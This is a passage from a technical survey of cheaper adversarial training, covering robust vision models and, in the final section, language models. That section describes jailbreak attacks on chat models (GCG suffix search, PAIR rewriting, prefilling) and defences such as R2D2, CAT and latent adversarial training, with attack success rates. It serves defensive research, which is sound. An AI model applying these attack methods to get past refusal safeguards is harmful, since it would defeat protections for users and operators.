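Here $f_S$ is the student, $f_T$ the teacher and *c* the weight on distillation. The temperature *t* divides the class scores before they become probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The student receives the perturbed image and is trained to match the teacher's output on the clean one. If the teacher gives a horse photograph 0.7 for "horse" and 0.2 for "deer", the student learns to output those probabilities even when the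 photograph is perturbed.

RSLAD, from 2021, goes further by using the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label when it generates the attack. Lee and Chung's 2025 paper used it to train the same ResNet-18 with four public CIFAR-10 teachers:

| Teacher | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's AutoAttack accuracy | Attacks that transfer to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 98% |
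| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 68% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 15% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (the record network) | 73.71% | 44.07% | 20% |

The least robust teacher produced the best student. An attack made against the student counts as transferring if the teacher's output on the attacked image is closer to its output under an attack made against the teacher than to its output on the clean image. When few attacks transfer, the teacher remains confident on images that fool the student, and the student overfits. Mixing the correct labels into a good teacher's outputs makes them more confident, and this also made the students less stable.

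The 2026 paper offers a cause. If a teacher confidently classifies an image using a robust feature that the student cannot represent, the student lowers its loss by memorising noise in that image instead. In the paper's two-class model, a teacher that assigns equal probabilities to both classes removes this pressure. The researchers prove this only for a simplified two-layer network, but it suggests identifying, before distillation, the training images that the student architecture never learns, and choosing a robust teacher that is uncertain about them.

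Lee and Chung's remedy, SAAD, gives each image a weight equal to the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's perturbed image. Entropy is high when the teacher is uncertain, so confident targets count for less. A variant, SAAD-C, also matches the teacher on clean images where the attack does not transfer. With the record network as the teacher, the CIFAR-10 results averaged over three seeds were:

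| Training | ResNet-18: clean | ResNet-18: AutoAttack | MobileNetV2: clean | MobileNetV2: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, no teacher | 84.27% | 40.85% | 83.52% | 41.54% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 82.70% | 46.46% | 81.79% | 46.50% |
| ARD | 84.63% | 41.66% | 83.66% | 41.24% |
| RSLAD | 84.28% | 44.42% | 83.22% | 42.56% |
| SAAD | 84.27% | 50.34% | 82.04% | 49.88% |
| SAAD-C | 85.54% | 50.14% | 85.16% | 49.34% |

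With a teacher whose attacks transfer well, SAAD reached 85.78% clean accuracy and 52.69% under AutoAttack. The gain of more than nine points over PGD is misleading because that baseline is weak. Pan and Yao's ResNet-18 reached 50.49% with PGD and weight averaging alone, so SAAD's clearest advantage here is about two points of clean accuracy.

Distillation looks more worthwhile on Tiny-ImageNet. SAAD's PreActResNet-18 scored 57.16% on clean images and 23.42% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.07% and 19.77% for Pan and Yao's averaged PGD. The two results come from different codebases, and SAAD's teacher came from work that trained with generated images, so its student probably benefited indirectly from extra data.

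### What the teacher costs

Using the record network as a teacher takes a lot of compute even if it is already trained. One forward pass takes about as much arithmetic as 95 passes through a ResNet-18, while the student's whole PGD-10 update takes as much as 23. A single teacher pass per image therefore multiplies training compute by about five. SAAD also needs the teacher's outputs on newly perturbed images, which cannot be computed in advance.

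One pass through a WideResNet-28-10 teacher takes only about as much compute as nine student passes, so each use adds roughly 40% to training compute. SAAD reached 50.35% with that teacher, the same as with the record network. The smaller teacher's weights take about 0.14 GB, compared with 1.5 GB for the record network.

If no public teacher exists for the dataset, someone has to train one, and a 100-epoch PGD run for a WideResNet-28-10 takes about ten times the compute of the same run for a ResNet-18. For a single student, that compute may be more useful for a longer hyperparameter search or for training on extra data. Training a teacher makes more sense when several students can share it.

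### Removing weights

Pruning sets weights to zero and keeps the rest. Simple methods remove the smallest weights, but a small weight can still matter for robustness. *HYDRA* (2020) introduced a method that learns which weights to keep while the network is under attack:

$$\min_s\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_{\theta\odot M(s,k)}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Each weight has an importance score *s*, and the mask *M* keeps the *k* weights with the highest scores. The symbol ⊙ means that each weight is multiplied by its mask entry, which is 0 or 1. The weights stay fixed while training adjusts the scores. Choosing the top *k* has no useful gradient, so the method passes the mask's gradient straight to the scores.

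Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, noticed that tiny score changes can replace many of the selected weights. S2AP therefore perturbs the scores in the direction that raises the loss and updates them from that worse position. In these results, it modifies HARP, a related method that can remove different proportions from each layer. Each cell gives clean and AutoAttack accuracy:

| Weights removed | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
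|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.36% / 50.10% | 81.73% / 51.28% | 62.42% / 34.60% |
| 90% | 82.10% / 50.34% | 82.31% / 51.83% | 55.00% / 25.61% |
| 95% | 82.68% / 49.50% | 82.49% / 51.04% | 43.85% / 22.07% |
| 99% | 81.46% / 42.98% | 76.29% / 44.93% | 34.18% / 15.75% |

Pan and Yao's unpruned ResNet-18, at 82.36% and 50.49%, is an approximate baseline for the first column. By that comparison, a CIFAR-10 network can lose nine tenths of its weights with almost no drop in either figure. Pruning does much more damage on ImageNet, where robustness falls nine points as the share of weights removed rises from 80% to 90%. On CIFAR-10, S2AP usually improves on the original HARP by about one point or less.

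The full procedure takes 100 epochs to train the dense network, 20 to learn the mask and 100 to fine-tune, which is 2.2 times a normal run. S2AP adds further passes. The fine-tuning is sometimes unnecessary. With the original HARP and 80% of weights removed, the ResNet-18's robust accuracy was 48.88% before fine-tuning and 48.86% afterwards. Fine-tuning was much more useful for a VGG16 with 99% removed, raising robust accuracy from 24.22% to 41.38%. An AutoAttack test straight after pruning can show whether fine-tuning is worthwhile.

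Pruning individual weights reduces storage more than running time. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 26 methods, explains that ordinary hardware gains little speed from it. Removing whole filters produces a smaller dense network that runs faster, but usually loses more accuracy at the same level of pruning. Only nine of the 26 methods were originally evaluated with AutoAttack, so older robustness claims deserve caution.

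### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores weights, and often activations, with fewer bits. Moving from 32 to 8 bits shrinks a ResNet-18 from 45 MB to about 11 MB. It can work without retraining, so it needs the least compute of the compression methods covered here.

*Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes a study by Costa and colleagues in which 8-bit networks resisted some attacks better than the full-precision versions, but those attacks were not adapted to the hardware. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), 2-bit and 4-bit ResNet-34 networks kept more accuracy than the 32-bit version at small perturbation bounds, but lost accuracy faster as the bound grew. Attacks that replace a patch of the image remained effective.

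This pattern fits gradient masking. The true gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based attacks can't use it to find a perturbation. Rounding inputs to 8 bits also doesn't remove a perturbation of 8/255, because that is a change of eight whole levels.

A controlled AutoAttack comparison of the same robust network before and after rounding seems to be missing from this literature. Anyone deploying a quantised model can run one:

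1. Run AutoAttack on the full-precision network and save the perturbed images.
2. Test those images on the quantised network.
3. Attack the quantised network directly, treating rounding as if it passed gradients through unchanged, and add the gradient-free Square Attack.
4. Count an image as robust only if it survives every test.

An 8-bit quantised network should score about as well under attack as the original. A much higher score is more likely to come from a weak attack than from a more robust network.

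### When to train a smaller network for longer

The scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues gives a rough limit on how far extra data can make up for a smaller network. In the 10¹⁹-FLOP example, a network a quarter of the compute-optimal size needs about eight times as many images and twice the compute to reach the same loss. A network an eighth of the optimal size needs about eight times the compute, and one smaller than roughly a twentieth cannot reach that loss with any amount of data.

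For up to a fourfold reduction in size, training a smaller dense network for longer takes about as much compute as the 2.2-run pruning procedure, and the resulting network runs faster on any hardware. Longer training requires many distinct images, because repeated passes over a small dataset lead to robust overfitting. On a small dataset, distillation from a public teacher is the better option. For a reduction of ten times or more, pruning is the better-supported choice on CIFAR-10 if storage matters more than speed. These recommendations are based on arithmetic and separate experiments, because no study has compared the options directly at equal compute.

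A network can also start small and gain channels during training. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raised accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 from 51.70% to 56.94% this way, with 21.4% fewer parameters than a ResNet-18 and almost the same number of operations. A version that grew into a standard ResNet-18 reached 56.52%. Both versions also smooth the loss with respect to the weights, which the 51.70% baseline does not, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from growth.

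## Making a pretrained vision model robust by changing few parameters

When training a robust network from scratch takes too much compute or data, the main alternative is adversarial fine-tuning, which is adversarial training that starts from a pretrained model. Because the model already recognises objects, training can be shorter and needs fewer labelled images. Updating only a small share of the weights also saves memory, but generating the adversarial examples still takes about as much compute.

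### What LoRA saves

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a small correction, which is the only part that training changes:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

The rank *r* is much smaller than *d* and *k*. Training usually starts with random values in *A* and zeros in *B*, so the network's outputs are unchanged at first.

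ViT-B, a common vision transformer with about 86 million parameters, has many layers of size 768 × 768. Full fine-tuning trains all 589,824 weights in such a layer. At rank 16, *A* and *B* have 12,288 values each, so LoRA trains 24,576 values, or 4.2% as many. With the Adam optimiser, the layer's gradients and optimiser statistics shrink from 7.1 MB to 0.3 MB. Storage shrinks too, because several tasks can share one copy of $W_0$ and keep only their own corrections. (The same property makes LoRA useful for defending language models and for patching deployed models against new attacks.)

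Each attack step still runs forward and backward through the whole network, including the frozen layers. LoRA skips most of the weight gradients, which reduces the arithmetic of a PGD-10 update from the equivalent of 23 forward passes to about 22. But multiplying by *A* and *B* adds roughly 4% to each adapted layer's arithmetic in every pass, which cancels the saving.

LoRA can be slower than full fine-tuning. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, measured 1.63 seconds per training step with LoRA and 1.12 without it. LoRA's many small multiplications probably use the GPU inefficiently. Because the weights stay fixed during the attack, an implementation could add *BA* to $W_0$ before the first attack step and separate them for the weight update, which should remove most of the slowdown.

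### Low-rank and sparse updates compared

Wang, Ding and Wang also propose sparse adversarial fine-tuning (SAFT), which trains a selection of the original weights and adds no new ones. It spends one epoch of adversarial training measuring the average size of each weight's gradient on perturbed images. It then selects the top 5% of weights in the attention and feed-forward layers and updates only those:

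$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(m \odot \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big)$$

The mask *m* is 1 for a selected weight and 0 for any other. The table shows results for a ViT-B with ordinary ImageNet pretraining, trained on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs at a bound of 8/255. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that separates each weight's magnitude from its direction and applies the low-rank correction to the direction.

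| Method | Trained parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Peak memory | Time on an RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.2 million | 85.04% | 41.16% | 6.55 GiB | 4.9 hours |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 4.7 million | 79.51% | 38.63% | 6.13 GiB | 7.1 hours |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 4.8 million | 80.16% | 40.29% | – | – |
| SAFT | 3.1 million | 82.55% | 41.61% | 5.58 GiB | 4.8 hours |

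SAFT matches full fine-tuning for robustness here, but not with every model or training loss. It was 2.1 points less robust on the smaller ViT-S and 2.7 points less robust on Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within local windows. With the MART loss, it trailed by 4.2 points on ViT-B.

The rule for selecting weights affects robustness. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 11.9% when Wang and colleagues chose weights at random, 25.4% when they chose the same share by gradients on clean images, and 44.4% when they used gradients on perturbed images. Selecting 1% of the weights lowered AutoAttack accuracy by just 0.8 points.

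On Tiny-ImageNet, LoRA reached only 4.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 14.34% for SAFT and 14.92% for full fine-tuning. Its clean accuracy was 55.5%, so the network had learned the task but not how to resist attacks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's low-rank constraint. However, they report only one learning rate for all methods and one rank for LoRA, so tuning these might reduce the gap.

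SAFT lowers peak memory by only 15% because activations take up most of the memory in this setup. Its backward pass still computes every weight gradient before discarding most of them. The saving grows with model size, to an estimated 4.5 GiB for a 632-million-parameter transformer with Adam. The selection epoch also has to store a score for every candidate weight, which takes about 0.34 GB for ViT-B. If that epoch updates all the weights, as the description implies, it needs at least as much memory as full fine-tuning.

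Changing fewer weights may improve robustness when test images differ from the training data. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 25.1% after full fine-tuning, 27.1% with LoRA and 28.2% with SAFT. Full fine-tuning had the highest clean accuracy.

All these models are less robust than a small network trained from scratch. Pan and Yao's PGD-trained ResNet-18 has about an eighth as many parameters as the fully fine-tuned ViT-B, but under AutoAttack it scored over nine points higher on CIFAR-10 and four to five points higher on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The pretrained transformer had better clean accuracy on all three datasets, by up to 10.8 points. Fine-tuning a large model is therefore a poor way to get robustness on small images, unless clean accuracy matters more or the application already depends on that model.

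### A different starting point for LoRA

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvLoRA, which changes the correction's starting value. AdvLoRA groups the columns of $W_0$ into *r* clusters and builds the two small matrices from the cluster centres and each column's distance to them. It then adjusts the matrices to bring their product close to $W_0$. During training, a learned factor α scales the correction.

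This loses a useful property of ordinary LoRA, which leaves the network unchanged until training begins. If the correction starts close to $W_0$, the layer's initial output is about 1 + α times the original, so the network changes before training unless α starts near zero.

Ji and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that matches images with text, on PGD-perturbed images and on videos with 20% of the frames perturbed. In their comparison, plain LoRA resisted attacks poorly, while full fine-tuning trained far more parameters. They measured how well the model retrieved matching images, videos and captions, so their scores can't be compared with classification accuracy. Wang and colleagues did not test AdvLoRA, Ji and colleagues' method, so whether it outperforms SAFT or DoRA is unknown.

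### Whether the starting model must be robust

Most public vision models were not pretrained for robustness, and several earlier methods work poorly when they start from such a model. The 2023 paper that introduced TWINS, a fine-tuning method, claims that "robust pre-training is indispensable to downstream robustness". AutoLoRA performed worst when it started from a non-robust model. RoLi, which first trains a new classifier head on perturbed images, failed badly when the layers below the head were not robust.

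In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) trace much of the difficulty to the perturbation bound used in training. They fully fine-tuned six non-robust models on five datasets and found that a fixed bound delays learning of the new task. With a bound of 4/255, validation accuracy first passed 5% around epoch 10 on Caltech, a dataset of varied objects, around epoch 25 on a dataset of car models, and after epoch 30 on one of aircraft models. Longer delays were associated with lower final clean accuracy.

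Their remedy is to start with ordinary fine-tuning and raise the bound gradually:

$$\varepsilon_t = \begin{cases} 0 & t \le T_1 \\ \varepsilon\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1 < t < T_2 \\ \varepsilon & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

Here *t* is the epoch, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the epochs at which the increase starts and ends. For example, with a target of 8/255, $T_1$ = 10 and $T_2$ = 30, the bound would be 4/255 at epoch 20. The first ten epochs would need no attack, which would save about 22% of the arithmetic in a 40-epoch PGD-10 run.

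Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy at the target bound:

| Model and dataset | Fixed 4/255 | Rising to 4/255 | Fixed 8/255 | Rising to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, Caltech | 79.97% / 57.16% | 85.43% / 56.39% | 68.87% / 38.10% | 80.27% / 38.67% |
| Swin, car models | 60.20% / 29.70% | 84.70% / 43.20% | 13.20% / 5.60% | 78.00% / 23.50% |
| Swin, dog breeds | 61.89% / 26.89% | 72.70% / 24.32% | 46.05% / 11.08% | 60.49% / 8.73% |
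| ViT, aircraft models | 6.40% / 2.80% | 58.60% / 13.20% | 3.00% / 2.00% | 57.00% / 6.70% |

The rising bound lets runs succeed that otherwise fail and improves clean accuracy in every row. Its effect on robustness is less consistent. On dog breeds, robust accuracy fell by more than two points at both bounds, and the aircraft classifier was still easy to fool.

Ngnawé and colleagues also report the average accuracy over all bounds from zero to the target, which they call expected robustness. For dog breeds at 4/255, this rose from 44.2% to 48.5% even though accuracy at the full bound fell. The average is useful if many attacks are likely to be weak, but it can hide a loss against an attacker who uses the full bound.

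A robust starting model is therefore unnecessary if training can change weights throughout the network. Wang and colleagues' ViT-B had 0% robust accuracy before fine-tuning and reached about 41% with either full fine-tuning or SAFT. No one has yet tested whether a rising bound would also help LoRA or SAFT.

### When the backbone stays frozen

A method that freezes the backbone (the pretrained part that extracts features) depends much more on the pretrained weights it starts from. *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) inserts a small trainable module, the adapter, partway through a network. During training, the attack perturbs the features after the third layer instead of the pixels, so the attack's passes through the network skip the earlier layers. The adapter learns to separate features that survive the attack from those that don't,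 and only the surviving features continue to the classifier.

On a WideResNet-28-10, training the adapter this way took 0.44 seconds per batch of 100 images, compared with 1.86 seconds for ordinary PGD training. Training the same adapter with attacks on the pixels took 1.19 seconds, so moving the attack away from the pixels accounts for about half of the reduction. For a transformer the size of ViT-B, the adapter adds 7.9 million parameters, about 9% of the model.

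These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 when the attacker has access to the whole network, including the adapter:

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full PGD training, no adapter | 85.7% | 48.4% |
| Standard backbone with adapter | 93.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD-trained backbone with adapter | 84.1% | 51.6% |

The adapter cannot make a standard backbone robust, because the attacker can still exploit the frozen layers before it. With a robust backbone, it raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.2 points. Some of that gain may come from gradient masking. On the same network, accuracy was 53.8% under the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack but 27.1% under AutoAttack's ℓ2 version, so the Carlini–Wagner attack missed many vulnerable images.

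Wu and colleagues also report 92.8% AutoAttack accuracy from a standard backbone. That figure assumes a gray-box attacker, who has the public backbone but not the adapter. Their ImageNet result of 70.8% at 4/255 also appears among the gray-box tests, although they list it beside results for fully trained robust models. These figures are useful only if the adapter stays secret.

Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, change even less of the network, under 1% of its parameters. They work with UniBind, which converts images, video, sound and other inputs into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar content close together. They freeze UniBind's encoders, add a small projection head after each one, and optionally train the head with rank-8 LoRA.

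Using LoRA in the heads raised AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet at 8/255 from 0.3% to between 2.4% and 5.3%, depending on the loss. If the encoder has already moved a perturbed horse image close to the embeddings for dogs, the head has little information left to distinguish the horse from a dog.

Even these low figures may be too high. On thermal images, one of the heads without LoRA had 74.5% clean accuracy but 93.0% under attack at 2/255 and 98.6% at 8/255. A proper attack can always leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy should never exceed clean accuracy, and it should fall as the bound grows. Liao and colleagues generated their training attacks in advance, so those attacks did not target the finished model. The test attacks may not have targeted it either, and the head may have learned to recognise the pattern they leave.

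### Making a shared image encoder robust

CLIP's image encoder produces embeddings that many other models use, including LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images. Fine-tuning the encoder for one classification task can change those embeddings so much that the other models need retraining too. FARE, the method in *Robust CLIP* (2024), avoids this by training the encoder φ to keep its output on a perturbed image close to the original encoder's output on the clean image:

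$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

FARE keeps the original image encoder $\phi_0$ fixed and fine-tunes a copy of it on images that need no labels. It updates the full copy, so it doesn't save memory the way LoRA does, but it saves retraining because one fine-tuning run can serve every model that uses the encoder.

An older method, TeCoA, fine-tunes the encoder with class labels and text. *Robust CLIP* compares how far each version's embeddings move from the original ones on ImageNet images, with an attack at 4/255. Both methods trained at that bound, and lower values are better:

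| Encoder | Change on clean images | Change under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE | 47.6 | 81.9 |

FARE reduces the attack's effect by a factor of 11 and distorts clean embeddings much less than TeCoA does. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA worked with the FARE encoder without retraining, and its clean performance was closer to the original than with TeCoA. That test did not measure robustness, because attacking such a large model takes a lot of compute. The embedding distances don't convert directly into robust accuracy either. (FARE models also appear in work on using extra compute at prediction time.)

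### Training on a few images per class

LoRA can also adapt CLIP when only a few labelled images are available. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2025) applies rank-2 corrections to the image and text encoders, which adds 3,072 trained values for a 768 × 768 layer. As written, the algorithm averages the pixel gradients over a batch and applies a single perturbation to all its images, which is a weaker attack than computing a separate perturbation for each image.

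The table gives their ImageNet results for a CLIP ViT-B/16, with ten attack updates per training step. Each cell shows clean accuracy and then accuracy under 20-step PGD:

| Images per class | Ordinary LoRA | Adversarial LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.24% / 4.73% | 42.88% / 22.38% |
| 4 | 71.52% / 5.12% | 65.93% / 45.07% |
| 16 | 73.41% / 5.51% | 67.00% / 57.56% |

One image per class is too few, since clean accuracy falls by 27 points. With sixteen, it falls by 6.4 points and robustness improves greatly. A single attack update per step reduces clean accuracy by only 1.4 points but gives 30.2% robust accuracy. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested with FGSM and PGD but not AutoAttack. Their baseline is ordinary LoRA, so the results don't show how much robustness the low-rank correction loses compared with full fine-tuning.

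### How inherited robustness disappears

If a team fine-tunes a robust model on clean images for a new task, the loss no longer includes perturbed images, so it does not penalise weight changes that make the network easier to attack. It can even encourage such changes by rewarding the use of weak signals that Prach and Lampert found ordinary classifiers can use.

Damaging a small share of a model's weights can remove most of its robustness. Wang and colleagues zeroed the 5% of weights in their fully fine-tuned ViT-B that had the largest gradients on perturbed images. Accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% lowered it only to 39.5%. Zeroing the selected weights is much harsher than fine-tuning and also reduced clean accuracy to 29.8%, so the result does not show how quickly robustness would disappear during normal fine-tuning.

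A new classifier head starts with random weights, so its early gradients can also distort the robust features below it. RoLi reduces this risk by training the head on perturbed images before adversarially fine-tuning the rest of the network. AutoLoRA instead gives the clean-image loss a separate low-rank branch, so that this loss interferes less with the robust features. Ji and colleagues note that AutoLoRA still updates all the model's parameters, so using LoRA does not make it a low-memory method.

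Freezing the robust backbone and training only a new head is the cautious choice when the new task is similar to the old one. Ordinary LoRA keeps the original robust weights, so the team can remove a harmful update later, but the network may be vulnerable while the update is active. Any further training, even on clean images, therefore needs a robustness test with PGD after each epoch and with AutoAttack at the end.

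### Results at small bounds

Many fine-tuning papers use bounds of 1/255, 2/255 or 4/255, so their results cannot be compared with results at 8/255. Ghiasvand and colleagues give their PGD test bound as 2, which probably means 2/255. Their 57.56% on ImageNet therefore does not show whether their method is better than SAFT, which reached 41.61% on CIFAR-10 against a stronger attack at 8/255.

Robust accuracy depends heavily on the size of the perturbation bound, even with the same model and data. Ngnawé and colleagues' ConvNeXt, trained with a rising bound, reached 57.7% robust accuracy on car models at 4/255 and 35.9% at 8/255. A model trained for a small bound also tends to keep more clean accuracy, so its method can look better on both clean and robust accuracy. A fair comparison uses the same attack, images, resolution and bound for both models.

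### Which option to try first

No single study compares all these methods, so this order combines the evidence above with the memory and compute estimates.

1. **Train a small network from scratch if the images are small.** With tens of thousands of labelled images at 32×32 or 64×64 pixels, a ResNet-18 should give more robustness in less time than fine-tuning a large transformer.
2. **Look for a public model that is already robust at the required bound.** Train a new head on perturbed images first, then fine-tune the rest adversarially if robust accuracy is too low.
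3. **Fully fine-tune a standard model with a rising bound.** If memory is short, use mixed precision and smaller groups of images before restricting which weights can change.
4. **Use SAFT if optimiser statistics are the remaining problem.** LoRA is the better choice if the selection epoch does not fit in memory or several tasks must share one model. Try more than one rank and learning rate, especially on a difficult dataset.
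5. **Use FARE for an encoder that other models depend on.** If there are only 4 to 16 labelled images per class and no other models to protect, try adversarial LoRA instead.
6. **Leave adapters on a frozen standard backbone until last.** They train quickly, but they offer almost no protection once an attacker obtains the adapter.

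## Adversarial training of language models at reduced cost

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into an embedding, a vector of a few thousand numbers. An attacker who controls only the text can replace, add or remove whole tokens, but can't change a word by a small amount the way an image attack can change a pixel by 8/255. During training, the defender can also make small continuous changes to the embeddings or to the activations of later layers, even though the result no longer corresponds to any text.

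Most of this research is on training chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which the jailbreak works, so lower is better.

### Why searching over tokens is slow

The gradient shows which way to move an embedding to help the attack, but there may be no token in that direction. Trying every suffix is impossible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token suffixes. GCG, the gradient-guided attack on text, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements and then tests each candidate with a forward pass. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) count 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes for five search steps. A full GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about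 20 minutes on an A100 GPU, according to *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a widely used set of harmful test requests.

The same paper introduced R2D2, which puts this search inside the training loop. It saves time by keeping its adversarial prompts from one update to the next, much as free adversarial training reuses image perturbations:

1. Start with a pool of 180 adversarial prompts, each paired with the harmful response that the attack is trying to produce.
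2. Pick eight prompts and improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Update the weights with the loss below.
4. Every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

$$-\log\big(1-f_\theta(\hat y\mid x')\big)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y\mid x')\;+\;L_{\text{chat}}$$

Here $x'$ is the adversarial prompt, $\hat y$ the harmful response, *y* a fixed refusal, and $f_\theta$ the probability the model assigns to a response. The first term lowers the probability of the harmful response, and the second raises that of the refusal. The third is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations. Without it, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

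Training Mistral-7B with R2D2 for 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests on average, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The trained model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat version. R2D2 helped less against attacks that differ from GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request.

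### Replacing the search with gradient steps

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), from Xhonneux and colleagues, perturbs the embeddings of the harmful request. Each attack step makes the harmful response more likely:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^{t})\big)\Big)$$

The attack applies PGD to embeddings, with a perturbation bound of 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. Its ten steps take ten forward and ten backward passes, about 1/128 as many passes as R2D2's five search steps.

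The training loss again has away, toward and chat terms, but the away term is now $\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$. This can fall without limit as the harmful response becomes less likely, so CAT nearly switches the term off once it passes a cutoff. The method trains LoRA corrections on a model stored in 4-bit precision, which also saves memory. A variant called CAPO needs no chat data. It discourages large changes in behaviour by comparing the model's probabilities with those of the original model.

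The paper reports that CAPO uses 299 times less compute in total than R2D2, but this assumes that R2D2 runs for 2,000 updates, while *HarmBench* reports 500. The difference in measured GPU time is much smaller. R2D2's run used 128 A100-hours, while *MixAT* (2025), which retrained several of these methods, needed about 13 for CAT on a similar 7-billion-parameter model. Not all of this tenfold saving comes from the attack, because R2D2 also updated every weight and taught a base model to chat in the same run.

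Adversarial training may need only one attack step. In a test with CAPO, a single step as large as the perturbation bound gave about the same robustness as ten steps, with a slightly worse trade-off between robustness and general ability.

### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the perturbation further into the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, expected this to work better because later activations represent more abstract features. Their version works as follows:

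1. Run the harmful request through the model and add perturbations at four layers (8, 16, 24 and 30), each with its own ℓ2 bound. Perturb only the positions of the request, not those of the response.
2. Use PGD to adjust all four perturbations together so that the harmful response becomes more likely.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and train the model to refuse.
4. Preserve usefulness by also training on harmless conversations, or by penalising differences from the original model's outputs on them. The penalty generally worked better.

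The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer.

| Training | MMLU | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 19.7% | 8.9% | 48.8% | – |
| Refusal training without attacks | 63.9% | 3.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 1 |
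| With embedding and latent attacks | 61.3% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 9 |

Refusal training without attacks gave most of the improvement against GCG with a ninth of the compute, but the resulting model did worse than the original against PAIR. Xhonneux and colleagues found no gain in robustness when they trained Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, using CAPO without the attacks. Refusal training alone is therefore a baseline to run first, but it can't be relied on to replace training with attacks.

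On Llama-2-7B, the combined method used about 36 times fewer GPU-hours than R2D2 and more than 700 times fewer passes. The difference in time is smaller because GCG can test its candidates in large batches.

### A low-rank defence and a smaller model to attack

Attack generation still takes about two thirds of the compute in latent adversarial training with eight PGD steps. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces LAT-ReFT, which reduces the compute for both attack generation and the weight update. The experiments cover text classifiers built from language models, not chat models.

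The method freezes the language model and trains one correction to the activations *h* at a single layer:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix *R* selects 64 directions, and *W* and *b* set new values along them. The rest of *h* stays the same. Llama-3.1-8B needs about 524,000 trained values, or 0.0066% of its parameters. The share is 0.0203% for Pythia-1.4B, the smallest model tested.

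The correction's effectiveness depends heavily on where it is applied. On Pythia, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token and 26% when it covered the last 20. Correcting only the final position is too late because attention has already carried the effect of earlier perturbed tokens into it. Corrections near the end of the network also worked poorly.

The method builds a surrogate by copying the model and removing a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward layers. To choose which neurons to remove, it multiplies each neuron's activation by the loss gradient, sums the absolute values over some clean examples, and takes the neurons with the lowest scores. It then runs PGD on the surrogate and applies the resulting perturbation to the full model for the weight update.

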